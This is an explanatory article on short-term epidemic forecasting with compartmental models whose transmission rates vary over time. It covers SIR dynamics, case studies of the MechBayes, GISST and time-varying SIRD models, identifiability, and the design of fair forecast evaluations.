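# Short-term epidemic forecasts from models with time-varying rates: how accurate they are and when policy should use them

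## What an epidemic forecast is and why the rates in the model have to change

An epidemic forecast gives probabilities for what health authorities will observe over the coming weeks, such as how many patients with influenza the hospitals of one state will admit next week, or how many deaths from COVID-19 a country will record the week after. Public health agencies began collecting such forecasts systematically in the 2010s, mostly for seasonal influenza, and did so on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic.

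Many forecasters use a compartmental model, which divides a population into states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered and describes the flows between them. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the classic early version in 1927. The simplest models keep the rates of flow constant. In real epidemics the rates change, often within weeks, so forecasters now let the model's rates vary with time.

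### The susceptible-infectious-recovered model

The susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model has three compartments. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infectious people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people have had it and, in the basic version, cannot catch it again. With S, I and R as the fractions of the population in each state, Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, gives the equations as

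dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The factor S scales that down, because contacts with immune people produce no infections. The recovery rate, γ, is the rate at which infectious people recover, so that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. (The recovered fraction R appears only in these equations. Everywhere else R₀ and R(t) stand for reproduction numbers, a clash of letters that the whole field puts up with.)

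A forecaster mostly needs the second equation, which factors to dI/dt = (βS − γ)I. When a new disease arrives, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. Infections then change in proportion to their current level, so when β is greater than γ they grow exponentially, with I(t) ≈ I(0)e^((β−γ)t). If β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 per day, infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day and double about once a week.

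One infectious person infects β people a day for 1/γ days, which gives a basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, of 1.5 here. Later, when some people are immune, the average number of people one infectious person infects is R(t) = R₀S(t), and the second equation becomes dI/dt = γ(R(t) − 1)I. The epidemic grows while R(t) is above 1 and shrinks once it falls below 1. With R₀ at 1.5, the epidemic peaks when S falls to two thirds, after a third of the population has caught the disease. In an SIR model with constant rates, only this fall in S can make a growing epidemic shrink.

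Modellers add compartments as the disease requires. The SEIR model, for example, has an exposed state for people who are infected but not yet infectious. With the same β and γ and an exposed stage of one day, Ma gets a growth rate of about 0.08 a day (0.547 a week) instead of 0.1, although R₀ is still 1.5. So a hospital cannot work out how fast admissions will rise from the reproduction number alone; it also needs to know the timing of infections.

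### Why constant rates fail

If β stays at 0.3 while nearly everyone is susceptible, infections multiply about sixteenfold in four weeks. If people cut their contacts by a fifth on the first day, β drops to 0.24 and infections only triple in that time. After one week the gap is much smaller, with infections growing by a factor of 2.0 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. An unforeseen change in β can therefore make a four-week forecast useless even when the one-week forecast is still usable.

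Behaviour is the most obvious source of such changes. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) defines the transmission rate as β(t) = c(t)·p, where c(t) is the number of contacts a person has and p is the probability that a contact transmits the infection. When people hear of deaths nearby, they see fewer people, and c(t) falls. The team fitted four models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. One model has a constant β, and in the other three β falls as deaths rise. The simplest of these three uses β(t) = β₀e^(−ζδI(t)), where δI(t) is the current death rate and ζ measures how strongly people react to it.

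Each of the three fitted better than the constant-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant-rate model also gave a lower R₀ everywhere, yet more total infections, and both errors recurred when the team fitted simulated epidemics whose true values it knew. This is probably because a single β has to represent both the fast early spread and the slower spread once people became cautious, so the fitted value falls between the two. With β fixed, the modelled wave can end only through a shortage of susceptible people, which takes too many infections. However, these were fits to finished waves, which are weaker evidence than good forecasts.

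Changes in behaviour can also cause repeated waves of infection, which the basic SIR model cannot produce. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) sets the transmission rate to β(t) = β₀(t)(1 − x), where x is the share of people who keep their distance. As infections rise, more people keep their distance, which lowers transmission until infections fall, people relax and transmission picks up again. The paper cites a review of 276 studies that modelled COVID-19 interventions, of which only 38 percent tried to include behaviour.

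Governments also reduce contacts by closing schools or telling people to stay at home. *Modelling COVID 19 in the Basque Country* dates the start of exponential growth there to around 10 March 2020 and the shift to slower growth, under control measures, to around 27 March. A constant rate fitted in the middle of that month would have been out of date by the end. It is hard to separate the effect of such measures from that of people's own caution. *Integrative modelling of reported case numbers and seroprevalence reveals time-dependent test efficiency* uses one factor for both, and estimates that the reproduction number fell from above three at the start of March 2020 to below one after the middle of the month.

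Seasons change R(t) more slowly. Gavenčiak, Monrad and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal variation in SARS-CoV-2 transmission in temperate climates*, used data from 143 European regions and adjusted for interventions. They estimated that R(t) for COVID-19 is 42 percent lower in midsummer than in midwinter (95 percent interval 25 to 53 percent). They assumed a smooth yearly wave that peaks on 1 January, so R(t) falls by only two or three percent in the four weeks after New Year, but by about 12 percent over four weeks around the start of April, which is enough to matter when R(t) is near 1. The size of the seasonal effect is disputed. *Inferring Seasonal Modulation of Early SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility*, which compared 118 countries, estimated an average amplitude of 0.064 for temperate countries. The European estimate is roughly 0.27, though the two may not measure amplitude in the same way.

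The timing of flu season also varies from year to year. Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that 11.3 percent of US influenza tests came back positive in mid-November 2026. In the same week of 2025, the share was under 2 percent.

New variants can change β abruptly. Liu and Rocklöv (2022), in *The effective reproductive number of the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2*, reviewed published estimates and found that Omicron's basic reproduction number was 2.5 times that of Delta, the variant before it. They also found that its effective reproduction number, which accounts for existing immunity, was 3.8 times Delta's. The second ratio should be larger than the first if Omicron also infected people whose immunity would have stopped Delta.

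Immunity also changes over time. Infection and vaccination lower S, while waning protection and new strains raise it again. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (2025) models waning as a flow from recovered back to susceptible. It can be very hard to tell the effect of immunity apart from the other causes. England's 2025/26 influenza season began unusually early, with a new branch of the H3N2 virus called subclade K. In *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season*, Hay, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) found that moderate escape from immunity, an R₀ ten percent higher or an earlier start could each explain the early rise, and that the surveillance data could not separate them. The difference hardly matters for forecasting next week's admissions, since each explanation has to match the growth already under way, but it matters a good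 deal for forecasting the height of the peak.

Changes in testing alter the number of reported cases without changing transmission. If a health department relaxes its rules on who may have a test, reported cases jump, and a modeller who doesn't account for the change will infer a higher β. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices* (Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues, 2020) simulated epidemics with a known reproduction number and abrupt changes in testing rules. Estimates of R(t) were temporarily off by up to a factor of two. A sudden change in the share of positive tests can reveal a change in testing, but a change in reporting delay leaves that share roughly constant and is harder to detect. Reporting and transmission can also change in the same period. *Integrative modelling* also estimates that the share of infections reported rose from 10–40 percent in early March 2020 to 25–50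 percent in April and May, the same spring that transmission fell. Forecasters therefore tend to model true infections and reported cases separately and let β(t) or R(t) vary over time, for example as the random walk described in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025).

### One hospital, three questions

Picture a hospital manager on a Wednesday in November, with influenza spreading. (The numbers here are invented.)

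A nowcast estimates how many cases or admissions have already occurred by correcting for reports still to come. If a hospital has recorded 31 influenza admissions for last week but some test results are outstanding, the nowcast might be 36, with the true number very probably between 33 and 42. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* describes how the New York City Health Department did this for mpox, using past delays between diagnosis and report.

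A hospital that asks how many patients it will admit in the week after next needs a forecast, such as a middle estimate of 60, with a 50 percent chance that the number will be between 48 and 74 and a 95 percent chance that it will be between 30 and 115. The range has to allow for everything that may happen in the meantime, including a cold spell or a school closure.

A scenario projection estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as how many patients hospitals would admit each week in January if a strain largely evaded the vaccine and schools stayed open. The modeller usually gives no probability that those conditions will come true.

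Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, describe forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones. Both rest on assumptions about behaviour and policy. A forecaster has to widen the forecast to reflect uncertainty about those assumptions, whereas a scenario modeller fixes some of them. A set of scenarios can therefore become a forecast if together they cover the main uncertainties and someone estimates how likely each one is.

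People can compare nowcasts and forecasts with what happened, but scenario projections are difficult to judge because their assumptions almost never come true in full (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*).

People often confuse these terms. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports on a workshop where Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London warned against calling them all "forecasts". He kept the word "projection" for an extrapolation that holds present conditions constant. The sixteenfold growth calculated above is a projection in that sense, and it becomes a forecast only when the modeller accounts for the chance that β will change.

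### Targets, horizons and hubs

The target of a forecast is the quantity it predicts in a given place, and the horizon is how far ahead the prediction is. FluSight, the yearly influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines both precisely. In the 2023–24 season, Kerr and colleagues report, teams submitted forecasts every Wednesday for 53 places: the 50 states, Washington D.C., Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. One target was the number of new influenza admissions in a week running from Sunday to Saturday. Horizon 0 was the current week, horizon 3 was three weeks later, and horizon −1 was the week that had ended the previous Saturday, so a forecast for it was effectively a nowcast. Teams could also give probabilities for five categories of change in admissions, from a large decrease to a large increase.

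A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, like the manager's 30 to 115. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) describes a hub that collected forecasts from multiple teams, each of which gave a median and eleven intervals nested around it.

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcome, then combines and scores them. A forecast made by combining several others is called an ensemble. The organisers of the German and Polish hub took the median of the teams' values at each probability level, so that one team's bad forecast would have little effect on the ensemble.

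### Who makes forecasts, and for which decisions

CDC launched FluSight in 2013 and still asks academic, industry and government teams for weekly forecasts (CDC, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, 2026). The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists contributors from universities, Microsoft, Walmart, Los Alamos National Laboratory, an army engineering centre and, in one case, a Maryland high school. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control also runs forecast hubs. In Britain, a modelling group called SPI-M-O reports during emergencies to SAGE, a scientific committee that advises the government.

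Health departments, hospitals and the public receive the forecasts. Kerr and colleagues cite a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said that predictive modelling would help their decisions in the next emergency.

Within one to four weeks, a hospital can change its rosters, open or close beds, and postpone planned operations. A health department can move staff and supplies between regions, or warn the public before a holiday. Vaccinating a population or training intensive-care nurses takes longer, so those decisions need projections that extend further ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub makes projections for 3 to 24 months ahead, and these helped support the decision to offer COVID-19 vaccines to children aged 5 to 11.

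## Turning a compartmental model with changing rates into a forecast

To forecast admissions two weeks ahead, a modeller needs the transmission rate, β(t), for those two weeks. The data can only show how many people are infectious today and how fast they have been infecting others, so the modeller has to assume values of β(t) after the last report. Two teams with the same compartments and data can publish very different four-week forecasts because they assume different future values of β(t).

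### The steps

Modellers choose compartments to suit the quantity they want to forecast. A forecast of deaths needs a route from infection to death with a realistic delay, and a forecast of admissions needs a hospital compartment. Each extra compartment adds at least one more rate to estimate, so most forecasting models have few compartments.

The modeller then sets a rule for how β(t) may change from day to day. Without one, a model with a separate β for every day could reproduce any series of case counts exactly, including the noise.

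The model also needs a part that links true infections to reported data, called the observation model. It accounts for the share of infections that tests detect, the delay before a report, the dip in reporting at weekends, and random noise. Steyn and colleagues describe the whole model as a hidden-state model, in which one probability distribution governs how the hidden infections and reproduction number evolve, and another governs what health departments report, given those hidden values.

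Fitting means finding values of β(t) and the other unknowns that make the reported data probable. In a Bayesian fit, the modeller starts from prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data, and ends with a large sample of possible epidemics. One way to do this is with a particle filter, in which the modeller simulates many epidemics one day forward, weights each by how well it matches that day's reports, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so that poor matches drop out. Steyn and colleagues found that 100,000 simulated epidemics gave stable estimates for their models of COVID-19 in New Zealand.

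Each surviving simulated epidemic has its own current number of infectious people and its own recent β. The modeller assumes a future path for β, runs each epidemic forward along it and adds reporting noise. With 1,000 runs, the median forecast for each day is the middle value, and the 95 percent interval leaves out the 25 lowest and 25 highest values.

### Ways to let β vary

The simplest rule keeps β constant between a few dates, such as the start and end of a lockdown, and lets it jump on those dates. This suits a period with a few sharp interventions, but is harder to apply when the dates aren't known in advance. O'Dea and Drake (2022), in *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters*, looked at an attempt to estimate the dates from German case counts. They judged that the data were informative about only one in three of the dates, so they preferred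 a random walk.

A modeller can also let β change at regular intervals. *A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling* (2025) compares weekly or two-weekly steps, separate for each region, with daily random walks that are correlated between regions. The daily version forecast deaths more accurately, but it also correlates the regions, so the shorter steps may not explain all of the improvement.

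In a random walk on log β, each day's value is the previous day's plus a random amount:

log β(t) = log β(t−1) + ε(t), with ε(t) normal, mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The logarithm keeps β positive. A small σ makes the estimated β smooth but slow to reflect a real change, while a large σ makes it follow reporting errors.

A spline instead produces a smooth curve by adding overlapping bumps of different heights. Inouzhe Valdes, Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Compartmental Disease Models with Time-Varying Transmission Rates*, used 23 such bumps for log β(t) in the Basque Country from February 2020 to January 2021. To prevent wiggles, they assumed that each height lies on the straight line through the previous two, apart from a random deviation. They did not make forecasts, but extending their curve by the same rule would continue its latest trend, so a β that had risen for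 two weeks would keep rising.

A Gaussian process puts a joint normal distribution on the values of the whole curve, with strong correlation between nearby days. EpiNow2, a software package for estimating reproduction numbers and forecasting, uses an approximate version. Steyn and colleagues object that such approximations make a model's mathematics much harder to follow. Score-driven updating is easier to compute, because each day's β follows directly from the previous day's β and prediction error. The time-varying SIRD model described below uses score-driven updating.

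A regression adds outside information, most often mobility data from mobile phones, whereas all these rules infer β from the epidemic itself. Drake, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *A data-driven semi-parametric model of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, multiplied a mobility index by a spline that represented everything else, such as mask wearing, and fitted the product to cases and deaths in the 50 states and Washington D.C. from March to December 2020. Until states began to reopen on 24 April, mobility explained most of the variation in R(t) in most states. After that date, the spline explained at least as much as mobility in every state. Mobility returned almost to its old level while R(t) mostly stayed near 1, so a forecaster relying on the spring relationship alone would have predicted explosive growth in the summer. A regression also needs future values of mobility, which may be no easier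 to forecast than cases.

### Ways to continue β after the last report

In an SIR model where nearly everyone is susceptible, a transmission rate β of 0.26 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day make the number of infectious people grow exponentially at β − γ = 0.06 per day. If 1,000 people are infectious today and β stays at its latest value, the number rises to 1,000 × e^0.42, or about 1,520, after 7 days and 1,000 × e^1.68, or about 5,370, after 28 days.

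The most common rule is to hold the transmission rate, β, at its last estimated value, though some modellers average over several days so that one odd report does not determine the forecast. Either way, the forecast assumes that the rate will not change. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) tested 14-day forecasts with β held fixed. They were well calibrated in the stable phase of the outbreak, but around its peak a purely statistical autoregressive model, which predicts each value from earlier ones, had lower errors.

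A random walk allows for change. Suppose the growth rate shifts by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation s of 0.01, which here corresponds to a daily change of about 0.05 in R(t). A shift on the first day alters growth on every later day, while one on the last day hardly matters. A shift with k days left to run moves the logarithm of infections by k times its size, so its variance is s²k². Added up over a horizon of h days, these variances come to about s²h³/3, and the standard deviation of log infections is

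s√(h³/3)

The standard deviation on the log scale is 0.107 at 7 days and 0.855 at 28 days, because it becomes eight times as large when the horizon becomes four times as long. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so its limits are the median divided and multiplied by about 1.2 at 7 days and about 5.3 at 28 days.

| Horizon | Infectious people if β stays at 0.26 | 95 percent interval if the growth rate follows a random walk | Infectious people if β drifts back towards 0.2 |
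|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,520 | 1,230 to 1,880 | 1,420 |
| 14 days | 2,320 | 1,280 to 4,190 | 1,790 |
| 21 days | 3,530 | 1,190 to 10,500 | 2,070 |
| 28 days | 5,370 | 1,000 to 28,700 | 2,280 |

At 28 days, the interval runs from no growth to a nearly thirtyfold increase. It would be wider if the calculation included uncertainty about today's values of infections and β.

Steyn and colleagues continue the random walk in this way, treating future reports as missing data and drawing new steps. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports intervals that widen with the horizon and contain most of the later observations, though too few in the older age groups. The forecasts were slightly too high because transmission of the BA.4 and BA.5 variants slowed after the forecast date.

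The step size of the random walk is hard to choose. Steyn and colleagues estimated a daily standard deviation of 0.24 for log R(t) in New Zealand's first wave, when the country locked down. If a forecaster continued that walk for 28 days, the 95 percent interval for R(t) would span a factor of about 12 either way, which is too wide for a hospital to use. A step size estimated from a quiet period would give narrow intervals, but R(t) would fall outside them at the next lockdown or variant.

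In the last column of the table, β returns to a mean. The gap between β and γ shrinks each day to 94 percent of its previous size, so R(t) drifts towards 1. O'Dea and Drake estimated the 94 percent figure for California and found that this rule forecast better than holding β at its last value, mainly because it overshot the peaks of waves by less. They suggest that R(t) returns towards 1 because governments tighten restrictions when cases are clearly rising and relax them soon after cases fall. The rule would do badly if a much more transmissible variant spread, because R(t) can then stay well above 1 for weeks.

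*Estimating dynamic transmission rates with a Black-Karasinski process in stochastic SIHR models* (2025) addresses a related problem, that the variance of a plain random walk keeps growing and makes long-term forecasts less certain. A Black-Karasinski process is a random walk on the logarithm of the transmission rate with a constant pull towards a mean, which stops the variance from growing without limit.

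A forecaster can also predict future values of β from past ones. *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States* (2026) compares the mean of the last seven daily values, a linear autoregression on those values and an ensemble of ten small neural networks. All three use their own predictions as inputs for later days, so an early error affects later predictions.

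Finally, a forecaster can assume a policy response, such as schools closing if admissions pass a threshold. The result is a scenario projection unless the forecaster also gives a probability for the closure. Models in which β falls as deaths rise, like those fitted to US states in spring 2020, already include such a response.

### MechBayes

Gibson, Reich and Sheldon (2020), in *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, describe MechBayes, a model they built to forecast COVID-19 deaths in US states. It extends the SEIR model with two death compartments. D₁ holds people who will die and D₂ those who have died, which lets the delay before death differ from the length of the infectious period. With numbers of people in place of fractions, and N for the population, the equations are

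dS/dt = −β(t)SI/N

dE/dt = β(t)SI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = (1 − ρ)γI

dD₁/dt = ργI − λD₁

dD₂/dt = λD₁

Here σ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, ρ is the share of infected people who die, and λ sets the delay before death. The priors centre on four days of exposure, two days of infectiousness, a fatality rate of 1 percent and about 25 days in D₁. The log of the transmission rate β follows a random walk with a daily standard deviation of 0.2.

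Reported cases vary around the detection rate p(t) times the number of people who become infectious that day. The detection rate starts near 30 percent and follows its own random walk on the log-odds scale. Reported deaths vary around a constant share of modelled deaths, about 90 percent. Reported cases and deaths both follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than simple counting noise. For every future day, Gibson and colleagues set β to its mean over the last ten days, and they did not try to predict changes in behaviour.

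The MechBayes team sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub every week, and evaluated those made from 10 May to 18 October 2020 for the 50 states and Washington D.C. The team submitted the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so it could not have tuned the model to them. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the median forecast and the reported number, was 32.9 weekly deaths per state. The hub's persistence baseline, which assumes that next week will look like the last, had an error of 47.1. The relative advantage was similar at every horizon, with errors of 21.7 against 30.6 at one week and 45.5 against 63.0 at four. MechBayes's 95 percent intervals contained 94.8 percent of outcomes, and the baseline's contained 89.2 percent. MechBayes ranked third by mean error among ten models that forecast the same places and dates.

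Holding β fixed did not make the intervals too narrow over those months, probably because the sampled epidemics already differed in their current β and the negative binomial noise was wide. In fact, the narrower intervals, such as the 50 percent one, contained the outcome somewhat too often.

One of the largest errors came on 25 July 2020, when the four-week forecast for Florida was too high by 2,861 deaths because the team's model had estimated fast growth from recent trends and possibly from faulty reports. Reporting faults were common. New Jersey added nearly 1,600 deaths in one day in June when it began to count probable cases, and a flexible β(t) turns such a jump into a surge in transmission. The team inspected every forecast, searched for news of reporting changes and used judgment to spread the added deaths over earlier days. Part of the forecasts' accuracy came from this weekly work,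 so another agency could not expect the same accuracy from the code alone.

Gibson and colleagues also reran past forecasts with parts of the model removed. The full model had an error of 27.9 deaths, compared with 37.5 for a version that used only death reports and 134.7 for one that used cases and deaths but held the detection rate constant. As testing expanded in 2020, the number of cases per death rose, and with constant detection the extra cases could only be fitted as extra infections. Adding case data therefore improved the forecasts of deaths only when the detection rate could change.

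### GISST

O'Dea and Drake built GISST, short for Gaussian infection state space with time dependence, to forecast cases, hospital admissions and deaths together. Its equations for susceptible, exposed and infectious people match those of MechBayes, with an average of four days in each of the last two states. Three further compartments follow:

dZ/dt = [p + r(1 − p)]γI − aZ

dH/dt = pγI − bH

dD/dt = qbH − cD

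Z holds diagnosed people whose cases have not yet appeared in the statistics, H holds people in hospital, and D holds people who have died but whose deaths the state has not yet reported. The probability of hospital admission is p, the share of other infections that become reported cases is r, and the probability of death in hospital is q. The constants a, b and c set the delays, and a and c depend on the day of the week. The letters for the rates are simplified here.

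The transmission rate combines a regression with a random walk:

log β(t) = β₀(t) + β₁·doses(t) + β₂·home(t)

The variable doses(t) is the number of vaccine doses given so far per resident, and home(t) is the change in time spent in residential areas, from Google's mobility reports. The intercept β₀(t) takes a random step each week, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to account for whatever the two variables miss. With data up to April 2021, O'Dea and Drake estimated β₂ at −3.76, so ten percentage points more time at home lowered β by about 31 percent. The vaccine coefficient was indistinguishable from zero, at −0.06 with a standard error of 0.34. The effect of time at home shrank from January 2021, in line with what Drake and colleagues found for the previous summer.

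O'Dea and Drake fitted the model with an extended Kalman filter, treating the random variation as normally distributed. Each day the filter predicts the mean and covariance of the epidemic's state, then corrects both when new reports arrive. Adding a week of data took less than four hours on one processor. For the forecast, they let β drift back towards γ as described above.

GISST was tested on California, with weekly forecast dates from 29 June 2020 to 26 April 2021, using the data as they stood on each date. The forecasts were scored with the weighted interval score, a penalty that rises when intervals are wide or miss the outcome. GISST beat the persistence baseline for cases and deaths throughout, and its scores were often close to those of the hub's ensemble. For hospital admissions it scored better than the ensemble at all 28 daily horizons, though only by a small margin at 7 and 8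 days. One likely reason is that GISST includes the weekend dip in admissions and the ensemble apparently does not.

The model greatly overestimated cases and admissions in December 2020. In the forecast of 14 December, the lower end of the 95 percent interval was far above the highest number of admissions that followed. GISST uses a single path of future β. O'Dea and Drake propose adding uncertainty about that path, a feature they see as a strength of the ensemble.

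This test is also weaker than the one for MechBayes because it covers only one state and the forecasts were made after the events. O'Dea and Drake set the step sizes of the random walks by trial and error and chose the rule for future β because it forecast better. Using data vintages keeps later revisions out of the inputs but does not prevent hindsight from influencing those choices.

### The time-varying SIRD model

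Çakmaklı and Şimşek (2023), in *Bridging the Covid-19 Data and the Epidemiological Model*, use only four compartments, for susceptible, infected, recovered and dead, but let all three rates change. On day t they model

new cases ~ Poisson(β(t)S(t−1)I(t−1)/N)

new recoveries ~ Poisson(γ(t)I(t−1))

new deaths ~ Poisson(ν(t)I(t−1))

where ν(t) is the death rate among people currently infected and a Poisson distribution describes random counts around a mean. The score-driven update for the transmission rate is

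log β(t) = log β(t−1) + α(C − Ĉ)/Ĉ

Here C is the previous day's new case count and Ĉ is the model's prediction of it. A separate component handles the weekly reporting cycle. The estimate of α for the United States is 0.48, so when cases are 10 percent higher than predicted, β rises by about 5 percent. The recovery and death rates follow similar rules. Because the update contains no random term, the method needs much less computing than one that infers a hidden random walk.

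After the last report, the expected surprise is zero, so β stays level on average. Each simulated future still has surprises, but they come from Poisson noise, which is small relative to large counts. For 50,000 expected cases, the Poisson standard deviation is 224, less than half a percent, and the resulting daily step in log β is about 0.002. Real epidemics change faster than that, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The main tests score only point forecasts, so they can't confirm this.

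Çakmaklı and Şimşek tested their time-varying model on daily US data vintages against constant-rate versions refitted to the last 30, 45 or 60 days. They measured root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. For the next day's cases, the 60-day version had 2.8 times the error of the time-varying model. At 30 days ahead it had 0.66 times the error, although the difference was not statistically significant. A model that reacts quickly carries a brief surge in cases into its 30-day forecast, whereas fitting to 60 days of data smooths the surge out.

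When only β could change, this version's errors in forecasting deaths were about three times as large one day ahead and twice as large 30 days ahead. As in the MechBayes experiment, a changing β alone was not enough to forecast deaths well.

The weekly version of the model had a lower error one week ahead than 11 of 19 teams in the US hub for cases and 19 of 28 for deaths. Four weeks ahead, it beat 2 of the 19 for cases and 5 of the 28 for deaths. Its case forecasts were better than those of the hub's ensemble at the start of waves and worse around their peaks.

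### Why a good fit does not show that a forecast will be good

Çakmaklı and Şimşek's model closely reproduced two years of daily US cases, including the waves and the weekly cycle, but most hub teams forecast cases four weeks ahead better than it did. A flexible β(t) can match almost any past because the fit chooses β for each day after seeing the reports, and it can also use reports from later days. Steyn and colleagues distinguish estimates of a day's R(t) that use later reports from those that use only data up to that day. Later reports usually reduce the uncertainty, but a forecaster never has them for the most recent days, which matter most for the forecast.

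Different combinations of rates, or even different compartments, can produce the same case counts, so modellers can't tell from the counts which is right. They call this problem identifiability. Early in an SIR epidemic, for example, case counts determine only the growth rate, β − γ. A growth rate of 0.06 fits β = 0.26 and γ = 0.2, which give a reproduction number of 1.3, but it also fits β = 0.16 and γ = 0.1, which give 1.6, and β = 0.56 and γ = 0.5, which give 1.12.

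Inouzhe Valdes and colleagues simulated 100 days of cases, with two waves, from a model with one exposed stage and three successive infectious stages. They then fitted four models to those cases: the original model, SIR, SEIR, and a version of SIR with three infectious stages. All four reproduced the daily cases almost identically, but only the models with an exposed stage came close to the true reproduction number over time.

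These fits all used the true recovery rate, γ. When the team halved or doubled it, the estimated peak in transmission changed in both height and timing. They conclude that case data cannot determine both γ and β(t), so they fix γ from outside evidence. The same problem arose with real data from the Basque Country, where several model structures matched the reported cases but implied different histories of transmission.

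The three forecasting models differ just as much. The average infectious period is about two days in MechBayes and four in GISST. In the SIRD model, the recovery rate for most of the sample is 0.0091 per day, which implies an average of 110 days, far longer than people with COVID-19 are actually infectious. Çakmaklı and Şimşek fitted official counts of recoveries, which presumably lagged far behind actual recovery, and they call their rates "implied" parameters for reasons like this. Their model still forecast deaths one week ahead more accurately than most hub teams did.

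So a forecaster does not always need the right parameters. Gibson and colleagues say they do not aim to identify them, and they found that short-term forecasts depended little on the assumed detection rate. All three pairs of rates above give the same 5,370 infectious people after 28 days, as long as β stays constant and most people remain susceptible.

The three values of γ give different forecasts once contact rates change. If people cut their contacts by a fifth today, the number of infectious people goes from 1,000 to about 2,190 after 28 days with γ = 0.1, about 1,250 with γ = 0.2, and about 230 with γ = 0.5. All three values fit the case counts from before the cut equally well, so a health department that wants to know whether the cut will be enough needs other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

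## Setting up a fair test of a forecast

A flexible β(t) can fit almost any past data, so forecasts should be tested on data that nobody had when the modeller made them. The organisers should settle the details of the test, from the exact target to the treatment of missing forecasts, before the outcomes arrive. If they choose afterwards, they can favour a particular model, even unintentionally.

### Fixing the target and the format

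The phrase "one week ahead" needs to be defined by dates. Cramer and colleagues explain that in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a one-week-ahead forecast of deaths submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 referred to deaths reported from Sunday 11 to Saturday 17 October. A team submitting on the Monday could use six more days of data than one submitting on the Tuesday, though most teams submitted on a Sunday or Monday. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) describes a tighter rule. Teams used data up to Monday and submitted by Tuesday afternoon, so "one week ahead" meant five days and "two weeks ahead" meant twelve.

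Both hubs collected death forecasts as 23 quantiles, the values that the outcome should stay below with probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. Teams gave quantiles for each week separately, and these can't be added to get the range for a two-week total, so the German and Polish hub also collected forecasts of running totals. The US hub made each team name one primary model and evaluated only that one, which prevented a team from entering ten versions and later pointing to the best.

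### Recording the forecast and the data behind it

A forecast needs a time stamp that its maker cannot change. Teams in the US hub uploaded files to a public repository that logged every change, and automatic checks rejected files submitted more than two days after their stated creation date. The organisers let teams correct bugs late if they confirmed that they had used only data available at the time of the original submission. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, counted 230 late or updated files among 3,555, about 6 percent. For those files, the organisers had to rely on the teams' confirmation.

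Many published tests are retrospective. The modeller picks a past date, gives the model only the data up to that date and forecasts what came next. This is often the only way to test a new method, but later information can still enter the model, and the forecast is then partly a fit to the data it is meant to predict. For example, the modeller may estimate the recovery rate from the whole epidemic, smooth the case counts with an average that includes later days, or let the transmission rate β jump on lockdown dates that nobody knew in advance.

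Tuning a model on the test period makes it look more accurate than it is, and this can be hard to spot. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance alone shifts each version's average score over one winter by about 5 percent, independently of the others. The best of the 20 will then look about 9 percent better than it is, on average. To avoid this, the team can tune on earlier seasons, freeze the model and score it once on a season not used for tuning. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes related practices across forecasting research, such as testing on a few convenient datasets and tuning rival models less carefully than one's own.

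A retrospective test also needs the data vintage, meaning the data as they stood on the forecast date. Health departments revise their counts, sometimes heavily. The Johns Hopkins University team, whose death counts the US hub used, moved some backlogs of late reports to the dates where they belonged, so the cleaned series lacks jumps that forecasters had to recognise at the time. Recent counts are also incomplete when first published, so a test on final data gives the model information that nobody had on the forecast date. The US hub therefore keeps dated versions of its data, and a fair test needs old versions of every other input too, such as mobility.

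### Building the baseline

An average error of 50 admissions may be excellent in a steep wave but poor in a quiet month, so organisers compare each model with a simple reference forecast. This is usually the persistence baseline, whose median is the last reported value and whose spread comes from past week-to-week changes.

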